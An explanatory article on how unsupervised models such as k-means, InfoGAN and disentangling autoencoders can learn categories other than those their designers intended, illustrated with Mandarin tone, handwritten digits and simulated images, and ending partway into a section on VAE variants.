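# When a Generative Model's Learned Categories Are Not the Ones Its Designers Intended

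## How a model sorts unlabelled data into a fixed number of categories

Mandarin Chinese has four tones, patterns of pitch that distinguish words. The syllable *yi*, for example, can mean "one", "to move", "already" or "art" depending on its tone. In *Unsupervised Learning and Representation of Mandarin Tonal Categories by a Generative CNN*, Schenck and Beguš (2025) trained neural networks on recordings of Mandarin syllables without tone labels, and gave each network four category slots to match the four tones. The training did not reserve those slots for tone, so they could instead have come to represent another sound contrast or the person speaking.

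The experiment used unsupervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model receives data without the right answers attached. Designers of such models often still have a grouping in mind, which in this case was tone. The groupings the model forms in training are its learned categories, and the designers can only check whether these match the intended ones by examining them afterwards.

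### Latent variables, generators and clusters

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model uses to explain the data. Green (2017) retells an old example in *Introduction to finite mixtures*. In 1893 the biologist Walter Weldon noticed that a histogram of body proportions in female shore crabs was lopsided, and wondered whether the population was diverging into two types. The statistician Karl Pearson then fitted a mixture of two bell curves to the measurements. The crabs were not labelled by type, so type was the latent variable.

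A mixture model of this kind is a recipe in two steps. First draw a group, where group k has probability ηₖ. Then draw an observation y from that group's own distribution f(y | θₖ), where θₖ stands for such things as the group's mean and spread. Summing over the groups gives the probability of any observation:

p(y) = Σₖ ηₖ f(y | θₖ)

Fitting the model means finding the proportions and parameters that make the data most probable, then using them to infer which group probably produced each observation. The fitted mixture can also generate new, artificial observations, which makes it a simple generative model. Neural versions replace the bell curves with a network, the generator, which turns a category code and some random noise into an image or a sound. In the Mandarin networks, the code was a row of four numbers, one 1 and three 0s, and a second network had to infer the code from the generated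 sound. The codes can correspond to any audible differences that make them easy to recover.

A generative model cannot simply disregard the variation that its designers find uninteresting. *VJEPA* (2026) contains a short proof of this. Split an observation x into a signal s, which matters for the purpose at hand, and a remainder n, which does not. If Z is the model's internal representation of x, then

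log p(x | Z) = log p(s | Z) + log p(n | s, Z)

and training that maximises the left side pushes Z to carry information about n as well as s. The proof concerns the representation as a whole. A generator with both a code and random noise could keep tone in the code and the speaker in the noise, or do the reverse, and would reproduce the data equally well.

Clustering is a simpler way to sort unlabelled data into categories. In k-means, the best-known method, the designer chooses a number k and the algorithm places k centres among the data. It assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. Each round lowers the average squared distance between the items and their cluster means or leaves it unchanged. The designer has to choose k because minimising this distance would always favour more clusters, until every item had its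 own and the distance was zero. Some methods don't require k, but the designer's expectations still tend to influence the result in other ways. Li, Xie and Rudzicz (2019), in *Representation Learning for Discovering Phonemic Tone Contours*, used mean shift, which groups items around dense regions in the data and takes a "bandwidth" setting instead of k. They tuned the bandwidth to give clusters that were plausible as tones, expecting between three and eight.

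A designer can tell the algorithm to find four clusters, but can't tell it that the clusters should represent tone. Zhao and Mac Aodha (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, call clustering without further information an ill-posed problem because many different partitions of the same data are equally valid. *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria* (2023) shows that one collection of photographs can be grouped by action, location or mood, depending on the criterion a user types in. All of those groupings are present in the photographs even when no criterion is given. A related impossibility theorem, tested on simulated images, covers hidden factors in general.

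Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, goes further and denies that a data set has one true clustering. The same objects can usually be divided into real categories in many ways, and researchers have to decide which categories count. A real category also may not form a cluster in the data. Hennig points out that men and women are a meaningful division of human beings, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ at all. Green similarly warns that the components of a mixture may be genuine subpopulations or just building blocks for an awkwardly shaped curve, and the equations are the same in both cases. For example, a lopsided histogram of crab measurements can require two bell curves even if there is only one kind of crab.

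### An invented example with pitch

In this invented example, two men and two women each say a syllable once with a low tone and once with a high tone, making eight recordings. The only measurement is fundamental frequency (F0), the physical quantity behind perceived pitch. Both men produce the low tone at 100 Hz and the high tone at 140 Hz; both women produce them at 190 and 230 Hz. A designer runs k-means with two clusters, hoping each cluster will contain one tone.

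If the clusters divide the recordings by sex, the men's mean is 120 Hz and the women's is 210 Hz. Every recording lies 20 Hz from its cluster's mean, so the mean squared distance is 20² = 400. If the clusters divide the recordings by tone, the low cluster contains 100 and 190 Hz, with a mean of 145 Hz, and the high cluster contains 140 and 230 Hz, with a mean of 185 Hz. Every recording then lies 45 Hz from its cluster's mean, so the mean squared distance is 45² = 2,025. The split by sex is the best solution by the method's criterion, because no other division into two clusters gives a mean squared distance as low as 400.

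Starting the algorithm from the correct low-tone and high-tone clusters does not help. Their centres are at 145 and 185, so the men's high tone (140) is nearer to the "low" centre and the women's low tone (190) is nearer to the "high" one. Both tones switch clusters in the first round, which leaves one cluster for men and one for women.

The invented pitches are typical of real voices. *Voice analytics in the wild* gives ranges of 85 to 155 Hz for men and 165 to 255 Hz for women, and *The Perception of Operational Sex Ratios by Voice* describes the difference in fundamental frequency as among the largest human sex differences.

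Subtracting each speaker's average pitch from their recordings, 120 Hz for each man and 210 Hz for each woman, reverses the outcome. Every low tone is now at −20 and every high tone at +20, so the split by tone leaves a distance of 0, while the split by sex still leaves 400. The recordings, the algorithm and k are unchanged, but the designer decided that a speaker's average pitch was dispensable and needed to know who was speaking in order to remove it.

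With four clusters and the original pitches, each of the four values gets its own cluster and the distance falls to zero. The clusters are men's low tone, men's high tone, women's low tone and women's high tone. Each contains a single tone, which is an improvement, but no cluster represents low tone for both sexes. Four filled clusters are therefore poor evidence that a model has found four tones, since two tones and two sexes fill them equally well. After the subtraction, only two distinct values remain, so two of the four clusters are not needed. In real recordings, where no two pitches are exactly the same, the extra clusters would divide whatever variation was left.

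Real Mandarin data show a similar effect, though less clearly. In *Computational Modelling of Tone Perception Based on Direct Processing of f0 Contours*, Chen, Gao and Xu (2022) trained a self-organizing map on pitch contours in hertz from four men and four women. This unsupervised method arranges similar items on a grid of prototypes. The map recognised tones with 89.7 per cent accuracy for the men alone, 76.7 per cent for the women alone and 72.8 per cent for everyone together. Accuracy was lowest for the mixed group, as the invented example would suggest, but it was already so low for the women alone that mixing the sexes can hardly be the whole explanation.

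Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised classifier on tone labels. With pitch in semitones, a logarithmic scale, it reached 97.4 per cent on the mixed group, against 72.0 per cent for the map. So the contours contain nearly everything needed to identify the tone, even across sexes. The map also trailed among the men alone (90.8 against 99.1 per cent), so part of the gap must come from its being a cruder method. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model does not really need explicit normalisation for the speaker, because training already teaches it to handle the variability. Their figures support this for the classifier, but much less for the map, which had no labels to learn from.

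### Renaming, error and mismatch

A learned category can fail to look like the intended one for largely unrelated reasons. One harmless reason is that the slots are numbered arbitrarily. Slot 1 may hold the falling tone and slot 4 the high tone, and a second training run may number them differently. Schenck and Beguš note that the slots of their separately trained networks do not correspond to one another. Green notes more generally that a mixture model stays the same however its labels are reshuffled, and adds that even where the groups have a real meaning, the numbering in the fitted model does not show which group is which. Someone therefore has to inspect the slots to match them to the intended categories.

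Error is different because the model has found roughly the right grouping but puts some items in the wrong group. In a real case, Li and colleagues trained a network to compress each syllable's pitch contour into two numbers, ran mean shift on the result, and obtained four clusters for Mandarin. The table gives the number of syllables of each tone in each cluster.

| Tone | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Cluster D | Left unclustered |
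|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone 1 (high) | 1 | 108 | 0 | 1 | 47 |
| Tone 2 (rising) | 163 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Tone 3 (dipping) | 12 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 53 |
| Tone 4 (falling) | 4 | 1 | 31 | 97 | 129 |

Cluster A is clearly tone 2 and cluster B is clearly tone 1, so these categories differ from the intended ones only in name. Cluster C is mostly tone 3 but includes a lot of tone 4. This is an understandable error because speakers often leave off the final rise of tone 3, leaving a low fall.

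Mismatch means that the model has learned some other grouping, perhaps perfectly. The invented split by sex is a mismatch that contains no errors. A table comparing that split with the tones would have the same number in every cell, as would a table for randomly filled clusters, on average. The table therefore cannot distinguish a model that has learned to group by speaker from one that has learned nothing. Li and colleagues prevented the model from grouping by speaker by using a single speaker for each language.

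The distinction matters for what to do next. More data or a better search may well fix error, but neither will fix the mismatch in the pitch example, where k-means had already found the best solution and a thousand more speakers of the same sort would only have confirmed it. The line is not always sharp, since the four clusters that combine sex and tone partly capture tone and partly capture sex.

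### What counts as a nuisance

In a study of tone, researchers call the speaker's sex a nuisance factor because it affects the data but is irrelevant to the purpose. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance for a task y as a variable n that affects the observed data x but carries no information about y, meaning that the mutual information I(y; n) is zero. They also prove that for any task with discrete answers, one can write the data as x = f(y, n), a function of the task variable and a nuisance independent of it.

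Under this definition, either tone or sex can be the nuisance, depending on which one is being studied. Every speaker in the invented recordings says both tones equally often, so knowing the tone gives no clue to the speaker's sex, and vice versa. The eight numbers give no reason to prefer either reading. *Visual Representations* (2014) concludes that when nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data.

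In speaker recognition the roles are reversed, because a system should identify a voice whatever the person is saying. *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications* (2024) therefore treats the spoken text as an influence to minimise, along with background noise, emotional state and health. For engineers building these systems, the split by sex would be a promising start, and subtracting each speaker's mean pitch would discard some of their best evidence.

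Nuisance information is also hard to remove. In *An empirical analysis of information encoded in disentangled neural speaker representations*, Peri, Li and colleagues (2020) examined x-vectors, numerical voice profiles from a network trained to recognise speakers. A classifier could identify the recording room from these profiles 99.8 per cent of the time and the microphone 91.0 per cent of the time. A further training stage meant to isolate the speaker cut the microphone figure to 57.4 per cent, but the room figure only to 97.3 per cent. These networks were trained with speaker labels, and training without labels does even less to make a model discard information about the room.

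### Checking learned categories against intended ones

The basic tool is a table of learned against intended categories, like the one for Mandarin above. All the other measures summarize that table as a number.

Accuracy needs a decision about which cluster stands for which category. The usual answer is to try every one-to-one matching and keep the best. If n(k, t) counts the items in cluster k and category t, m is a matching, and N is the total number of items, then

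accuracy = max over m of Σₖ n(k, m(k)) / N

For the Mandarin table, the best matching pairs A with tone 2, B with tone 1, C with tone 3 and D with tone 4. It classifies 421 of the 476 clustered syllables correctly, or 88 per cent. Counting the 259 unclustered syllables as misses lowers the figure to 57 per cent, so readers need to know which denominator a reported accuracy uses. With k clusters and k categories, the best matching always scores at least 1/k, or 25 per cent for four tones.

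A looser rule lets several clusters stand for one category. Chen and colleagues scored their map this way, assigning a tone to a prototype if at least 68 per cent of the items mapped to it had that tone. The rule suits a map with 100 prototypes. But the four clusters of sex and tone combined would also get a perfect score under it, and that score would not show that half of what they encode is sex.

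Normalized mutual information (NMI) avoids matching altogether. Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's cluster C reduces the uncertainty about its intended category G, and the entropy H is the uncertainty itself:

I(C; G) = Σ p(c, g) ln [ p(c, g) / (p(c) p(g)) ]

H(C) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), and likewise for H(G)

NMI = 2 I(C; G) / (H(C) + H(G))

Here p(c, g) is the share of all items that fall in cluster c and category g. The score is 0 when the groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical up to renaming. Li and colleagues preferred it to accuracy because it does not require equal numbers of clusters and categories. They report an NMI of 0.753 for Mandarin, against 0.645 for a k-means baseline. Their table yields 0.753 only if the unclustered syllables are left out, whereas k-means had to assign every syllable to a cluster. They acknowledge that the advantage comes from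 being able to leave syllables unclustered.

NMI has a weakness of its own. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, show that it favours groupings with too many groups. In their extreme case every item has a cluster to itself. Such a grouping reveals nothing, and yet its mutual information with any set of categories is the highest possible. They propose a corrected measure that also counts the information needed to describe the table, and that divides by the entropy of the true categories alone. The eight invented recordings show the bias on a small scale:

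| Learned grouping | Accuracy for tone | NMI with tone | NMI with sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, by tone | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Two clusters, by sex | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Four clusters, sex and tone combined | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Eight clusters, one recording each | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Best-matching accuracy is 50 per cent both for a grouping that ignores tone and for one that separates the tones completely. Normalised mutual information (NMI) differs between the two, but it is 0.5 for a grouping that puts every item in its own category.

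The model can train without labels, but all of these checks need at least a labelled sample. Labels for the intended category are not enough. An NMI of 0.67 with tone does not show that the model learned tone rather than sex, because the NMI with sex, in the last column, is also 0.67. A sound check therefore scores the learned categories against the intended category and every nuisance factor that can be labelled, such as speaker, sex, vowel or microphone, though it will still miss any factor that nobody thought to label.

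The factors must also vary independently in the test data, or a classifier may score well on one by detecting another. Peri and colleagues found this flaw in earlier work that tested whether x-vectors revealed which sentence was spoken. Some sentences in the data were spoken only by particular speakers, so a classifier could have identified the sentence by recognising the voice. For their own test, Peri and colleagues kept only ten sentences that every speaker had read.

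## Handwritten digits: sorting by digit or by slant

MNIST is a public collection of 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. The intended categories are the digits 0 to 9, which appear about equally often. But the images also differ in slant, stroke thickness and width, and a model could sort them into ten groups by any of these instead. In 2016 a generative model called InfoGAN sorted them mostly by digit without any labels. But nothing in its training objective favours digits over slant, and later attempts to repeat or extend the result show how easily a model can sort the images differently.

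### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, the noise, into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image, real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. The objective is

min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

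where the first average runs over real images x and the second over the noise. The networks take turns. In one step the training program adjusts the discriminator to increase V, which means higher probabilities for real images and lower ones for generated images. In the next it adjusts the generator to decrease V, which means images that the discriminator rates as more probably real.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

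D(x) = P_data(x) / (P_data(x) + P_G(x))

where P_data(x) and P_G(x) are the probabilities of image x among real and generated images. If the generator reproduces the real images in their true proportions, D(x) is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator can only guess.

V depends on the generated images as a collection, not on which noise produces which image. Changing a single number in z might therefore alter the slant of one digit and turn another from a 3 into an 8. In *InfoGAN* (2016), Chen, Duan and colleagues changed the objective so that some inputs would have a consistent meaning.

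### What InfoGAN adds

InfoGAN splits the generator's input into noise z and a code c. For MNIST, z had 62 numbers, and c had one categorical variable with ten equally likely values and two continuous variables between −1 and 1. The designers hoped that the categorical variable would come to represent the digit, and the continuous variables its angle and stroke thickness.

A plain GAN can reach its optimum without using the code. InfoGAN therefore adds a Q-network, which takes a generated image and estimates which code produced it. In each round of training, the program draws one of the ten codes at random, say the seventh, and the generator turns it and some noise into an image. The discriminator returns the probability that the image is real, and the Q-network returns ten probabilities, one per code. The program then adjusts the generator and the Q-network to make the image look more real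 and to raise the seventh probability. The Q-network's target is always the code that the program drew, not a digit label.

In mathematical terms, the added reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the generated image x = G(z, c). By definition,

I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x) = H(c) + E[log P(c | x)]

Here P(c | x) is the true probability that image x came from code c, which is too hard to compute for a neural generator. The Q-network supplies an estimate, Q(c | x), and

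E[log P(c | x)] = E[log Q(c | x)] + E[KL(P(· | x) ‖ Q(· | x))]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimated probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Leaving it out gives

I(c; x) ≥ E[log Q(c | x)] + H(c) = L(G, Q)

and the full objective is

min over G and Q, max over D of V(D, G) − λ L(G, Q)

with λ usually set to 1 for categorical codes. For ten equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 10, or about 2.30. L reaches this maximum when the Q-network gives the correct code a probability of 1 every time.

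Neither V nor L is defined in terms of digits, so ten bands of slant, from the most left-leaning tenth of the images to the most right-leaning, would score exactly as well as the ten digits. The same is true of any rule that divides the real images into ten groups of equal size, provided that a network can tell from an image which group it belongs to. Suppose the generator produces images from group k, in their natural proportions, whenever it receives code k. Each code comes up a tenth of the time, so the generated images as a whole match the real ones and V is at its optimum. The Q-network can always recover the code, so L is 2.30.

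Real networks may still be slightly more likely to sort by digit. Slant varies continuously, so many images lie close to the border between two bands, where the Q-network will make mistakes. Fewer images lie halfway between a 3 and a 7. The two continuous codes can also represent slant and width, so the categorical code doesn't have to. These inductive biases can make sorting by digit more likely, but they don't guarantee it.

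### The 2016 result and a replication

Chen, Duan and colleagues found that L quickly rose to about 2.30 on MNIST. L stayed low in an ordinary GAN with a Q-network attached but no reward for using the code. This showed that the Q-network could recover the code, but L would also have reached 2.30 if the code had sorted the images into bands of slant. To test whether the code sorted them by digit, the researchers matched each of its ten values to a digit and used the Q-network as a classifier, which got 5 per cent of the images wrong. One continuous code controlled rotation and the other controlled width.

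The categorical codes took on different meanings in other image collections. On photographs of house numbers, one of four ten-way codes controlled what appeared next to the central digit. On photographs of celebrities, one of ten such codes captured which way the face was turned. For computer-generated faces and chairs, Chen, Duan and colleagues ran the training five times and showed the result most similar to earlier work that used labels, so those pictures do not show how often a code takes on the intended meaning.

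In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) retrained InfoGAN on MNIST with the published settings. In every run the discriminator eventually classified all images as real, so they took their results from well before that point. In five randomly chosen runs, they varied one code at a time. The digit changed as the continuous codes varied, and the same digit appeared under more than one value of the categorical code. They also passed real images through the Q-network, kept the codes it returned and varied only the noise. The digit often changed, so some of the information about it was in the noise.

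The number of continuous codes and categories also mattered. With three continuous codes instead of two, more of the digit's identity moved into them. With only two categories for ten digits, it spread into the continuous codes and the noise, as expected. Using twenty categories reduced the digit information in the noise, but some remained in the continuous codes. A more stable type of GAN stopped the discriminator from breaking down, but the other problems remained.

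Kim and Mnih were proposing a rival method, and they judged these runs by eye without giving an error rate. Their result still shows that someone who repeats the experiment cannot count on getting a digit code. It doesn't refute the 5 per cent figure, since a code can track the digit in most images while the noise changes the digit in others.

### When some digits are rarer than others

Grouping by digit scores as well as grouping by bands of slant only if the digits are equally common. Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, used 50 random sets of unequal digit frequencies. In one, the rarest digit made up 3.3 per cent of the images and the most common 14.7 per cent. A generator that gave each digit its own code would still produce each digit 10 per cent of the time. By the formula above, the best discriminator would then give an image of the rarest digit only a 25 per cent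 chance of being real, and an image of the most common digit a 60 per cent chance. Training therefore pushes the generator away from the intended grouping, but not from ten equal bands of slant.

On these unequal collections, InfoGAN often mixed several digits under one code or spread one digit over several codes. Ojha and colleagues responded by letting training adjust the category sizes p₁ to p₁₀. An ordinary random draw gets in the way of this, because a tiny change in a probability usually leaves the drawn category the same and so gives no hint about which way to adjust it. They replaced the draw with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax:

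cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The gᵢ are random numbers from a fixed distribution. When τ is 0.1, nearly all the weight falls on one category, but the result still changes smoothly with the sizes. Training began from equal sizes because a very uneven start was hard to correct.

Adjustable sizes make a digit code possible again but don't favour it, and in some runs the categories still grouped the images by rotation. The objective as Ojha and colleagues write it slightly favours equal bands of slant over digits, because H(c) is no longer fixed and is highest for equal categories. It is 2.30 for ten equal bands of slant, but only 2.20 for the digits in the version described above. If the program treats H(c) as a constant, as the original InfoGAN does, the two groupings score equally on the objective.

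### Altered copies of the same image

The other remedy in *Elastic-InfoGAN* is a contrastive loss, which trains the Q-network to respond alike to an image and an altered copy of it. For the digits, the program made each copy by rotating the image by up to 10 degrees and zooming in or out by up to a tenth. A batch of N images thus becomes 2N. For image i with its copy j, the loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(fᵢ, fⱼ)/τ′) / Σ exp(sim(fᵢ, fₖ)/τ′) ]

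where the sum runs over every image k in the enlarged batch except i itself. Here f is the list of activations in the Q-network's second-to-last layer, sim measures the similarity of two such lists, and τ′ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss falls when an image resembles its own copy more than it resembles the others. Activations that change with every small rotation raise the loss, so fine differences in slant become a poor basis for the categories.

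The loss also pushes apart any two different images, even if both show a 4, because the program has no labels identifying the digits. On average, about 12 per cent of these pairs showed the same digit, compared with the 10 per cent expected if all ten digits were equally common.

Ojha and colleagues measured the results by generating 1,000 images per code and using a classifier trained on labeled data to predict the category of each image. The table gives the NMI between the codes and the predicted categories. The car and chair images are computer renderings of ten models each, seen from many angles, and the face images come from videos of 40 people.

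| Method | Digits | Cars | Chairs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN, equal category sizes | 0.777 | 0.499 | 0.253 | 0.666 |
| Learned sizes | 0.836 | 0.400 | 0.236 | 0.760 |
| Learned sizes, copies made alike | 0.878 | 0.582 | 0.454 | 0.765 |
| Learned sizes, full contrastive loss | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.792 |
| True sizes supplied | 0.783 | 0.451 | 0.174 | 0.694 |
| True sizes, full contrastive loss | 0.801 | 0.784 | 0.592 | 0.742 |

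On the digits, learned sizes account for about half of the improvement. On the cars, they seem to lower the score from 0.499 to 0.400, but the standard deviations over 25 runs were 0.205 and 0.309, so the drop could be chance. The rise to 0.850 is much more reliable, with a standard deviation of 0.068. Without the contrastive loss, some codes corresponded to different cars in the same pose.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Elastic-InfoGAN* (2020) objected that the contrastive loss had little to do with unequal classes and would probably help ordinary InfoGAN too. Ordinary InfoGAN with this loss reached 0.838 on the digits and 0.617 on the cars. The reviewer was right that the loss helps by itself, but learning the class sizes helps further.

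More surprisingly, the true sizes helped very little. They raised the score on the digits from 0.777 to 0.783, well within the variation between runs. Ojha and colleagues suggest that near-identical images count for less than their number would imply, so the effective sizes differ from the true ones, but they say this needs further investigation. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) also asked for more analysis of this point.

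A simpler explanation may be that supplying the sizes fixes only the share of images each category holds. A category with 14.7 per cent of the images could just as well contain the thickest strokes. Fixed sizes could also hinder training, because if the smallest category starts to collect a common digit early on, it cannot grow to fit that digit as a category with a learned size can.

Both of the paper's measures compare the codes only with the intended categories, so the evidence for rotation and pose consists of sample images.

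### Who chooses the alterations

A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9. Ojha and colleagues used mirror images for the cars, chairs and faces but not for the digits, presumably because a 2, unlike a car, becomes something else when mirrored. Making these choices requires knowing which categories are wanted, so the designer's intention arguably influences the training even though there are no labels.

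Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that, in computer vision generally, choosing which changes a model should ignore is a form of human supervision. Mirroring an image is usually harmless in object recognition, but it can reverse the meaning of a road sign. *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained to ignore orientation, colour and texture cannot use them when they matter.

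Ojha and colleagues reply that the alterations are not meant to cover all the ways in which members of a class differ. They only rule out some features as a basis for grouping, and the model has to find the rest itself. The results for cars support this. Small rotations, slight crops and mirroring cannot turn a front view into a side view, yet the finished model grouped very different views of the same car. Making copies alike raised the score for cars only to 0.582, and most of the gain came after the loss also pushed different images apart. For digits, however, making copies alike was enough to bring the score to 0.878, close to the final 0.889.

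Designers can decide the outcome by ruling out the groupings they don't want, even though the reply is right that the alterations do not specify the answer. In the invented example with pitch, subtracting each speaker's average only ruled out a grouping by sex, which was enough to reverse the result. A researcher who wanted to sort handwriting by slant would have to leave out the rotations.

More data would not remove the need for this choice. *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of data with signal and noise components. In this setting, training with labels achieves the best performance given enough data, whatever the alterations, but training without labels does so only if the alterations are sufficiently aligned with the noise, even with unlimited data. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025), different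 tasks may need very different alterations, and how to derive them from the desired result remains a fundamental open question.

One could object that every learning system involves human choices, so calling them supervision makes the word meaningless. Lao accepts that learning requires assumptions, but argues that this is a reason to state them. Under the proposed checklist, researchers would report which alterations they used, how they selected their data and whether they started from an already trained model.

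### Digit clustering in 2026

Recent methods can sort MNIST images very well without labels if the images are altered in suitable ways during training. In *Converge to Surprise*, Zhang and Liu (2026) split each image into two halves, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, alter each half independently, and train a network to assign each half to a cluster. If pₖ is the share of halves assigned to cluster k, two unrelated halves would both be assigned to it with probability pₖ². The training objective rewards clusters that receive both halves of an image more often than that. The network can use up to 64 clusters and is not given the true number.

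With random rotation, cropping and changes in brightness and contrast, the model used an average of 10.1 clusters over ten runs and matched the digits with 97.9 per cent accuracy. Without these alterations, accuracy fell to 30.1 per cent and the clusters reflected stroke thickness, brightness and overall shape. These features are visible in both halves of an image, so clustering by them satisfies the objective unless the alterations make them unreliable.

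Zhang and Liu also used USPS, a smaller collection of digits whose zeros range from tall and thin to short and wide. Here they added an alteration that stretches or squeezes an image along one axis, and accuracy rose from 83.4 to 93.4 per cent. The network received no labels, but its designers knew that the zeros varied in this way and that the variation was irrelevant. The method performs less well on more complicated photographs.

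Other methods share InfoGAN's preference for equal groups. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) shows that many common methods for learning from unlabelled images favour features that divide the data evenly. They can therefore miss the intended classes when some are much rarer than others. Changing the objective to favour a few large groups and many small ones improved results on such data. *Utilization of Neighbor Information for Image Classification with Different Levels of Supervision* (2025) found that image clustering can work without a term that rewards even groups, but it leaves tests on unbalanced collections to future work.

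Outside handwriting, the irrelevant feature can be harder to spot. Medical images of different conditions often look alike, and *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) warns that the images may cluster by how the machine took them instead of by anything clinically relevant.

In other methods, the user states how the images should be grouped. *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025) groups the same animal pictures by colour or by species, depending on the prompt. *CoTeMIC* (2026) describes several related methods, some of which use a language model to write reference texts for a criterion and then compare the images with those texts. Such methods rely on models that have already learned to connect pictures with words, so they draw on a great deal of human description even when the collection has no labels.

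*LevelFirst* (Ma, 2026) has the user answer ten questions instead. A vision-language model first proposes specific names under general ones, such as "fire truck" under "truck". Three questions then ask whether the specific names under a general one are a single kind or several, and the other seven ask whether to merge particular pairs of groups. The test images include CIFAR-100, which has two official sets of labels, one with 100 fine classes and one with 20 broader ones. A method that uses only the photographs must return the same grouping for both, so it must be wrong about at least one.

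Ma scored the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how far two groupings agree on which images belong together, corrected for chance and here multiplied by 100. When the intended classes were broad, LevelFirst scored 78.4, while asking ten questions about merging alone scored 66.5. For fine classes, they scored 74.5 and 74.8 respectively. LevelFirst averaged 75.4 over all the tests, and three simpler methods averaged at most 61.4. Those methods received the true number of classes but asked no questions, though they also lacked the proposed names. A program acted as the user in these tests, answering from the benchmark's labels. When Ma reversed each answer with a probability of one in ten, performance fell by more than the limit set in advance.

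## Simulated images: why data alone cannot pick out the intended factors

A program draws each simulated image from settings such as the object's shape, size, colour and position. These settings, called the factors of variation, give researchers a complete list of the ways the images vary. Nobody has such a list for handwritten digits. Researchers call a model disentangled if each factor has its own part of the model's representation, and they can check this exactly with simulated images.

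Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained thousands of models on such images and found that the factors the models recovered depended heavily on chance. They also proved that every method that learns from unlabelled data alone has the same problem as InfoGAN, whose objective could not distinguish digits from equal bands of slant.

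### The problem with two coins

Suppose a program flips two fair coins for each picture. Coin a determines whether it draws a square or an ellipse, and coin b determines whether the shape goes on the left or the right. We can define a third variable, c, that is 0 when a and b match and 1 when they differ.

| Picture | a (shape) | b (side) | c (a differs from b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
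| Square on the right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ellipse on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ellipse on the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the squares have c = 0, and so do half of the ellipses. So a and c are two independent fair coins, exactly as a and b are. If the original generator is G(a, b), then a second generator can start from a and c instead:

G′(a, c) = G(a, a XOR c)

XOR gives 0 when its two inputs agree and 1 when they differ, so the second generator computes b and then draws the same picture as the first. Both generators produce the four pictures equally often, so no number of pictures is enough to tell which generator produced them.

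A model that learned a and c would put left-hand squares and right-hand ellipses in one category. This category looks contrived if we start from shape and side, but side looks contrived if we start from a and c, because b is 1 exactly when a differs from c. A similar swap of variables causes problems for probes meant to detect truth inside language models.

The example works only if coin b is fair. If 70 per cent of the shapes were on the right, c would be 1 for 70 per cent of the squares but only 30 per cent of the ellipses. A method that required independent factors could then reject the pair a and c. Requiring independence does not solve the problem for continuous factors such as size or angle, whatever their distribution.

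### The theorem

The theorem itself concerns continuous factors. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be two or more independent hidden factors with a probability density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f, from the possible values of z to the same set of values, for which

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, at almost every u

The first line means that the scrambled factors f(z) have the same distribution as the originals, so they are independent too. The second means that changing any one original factor changes all the scrambled ones. A generator that is given f(z), undoes f and then draws the picture produces the same images in the same proportions. Any representation that separates the factors in z must therefore mix up those in f(z), and nothing in the images favors z over f(z).

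The proof builds f in a few steps. It first replaces each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then replaces the percentile by the matching value of a standard normal distribution. Independent standard normal variables form a round cloud, which keeps its shape under any rotation or reflection. With two such variables, n₁ and n₂, one possible reflection is

m₁ = 0.8n₁ − 0.6n₂

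m₂ = −0.6n₁ − 0.8n₂

Each new variable has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. So m₁ and m₂ are again independent standard normal variables, although each depends on both of the old ones. The last step converts them back to percentiles and then to the original scales. Other reflections give other scrambles, so there are infinitely many.

In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress that even unlimited data would not help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already reached a similar conclusion in 1999 about separating mixed signals. The main novelty in 2019 was the explicit construction in which every factor affects every scrambled one.

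### Twelve thousand models

The theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but not whether training produces them in practice. To test this, Locatello and colleagues compared six variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers with some uncertainty about each, and a decoder, which redraws the image from them. Training rewards accurate redrawing and penalises lists that stray from independent standard normal variables. The six variants strengthen or alter this penalty in the hope that each number will capture one factor. One of them was FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih had proposed as a rival to InfoGAN.

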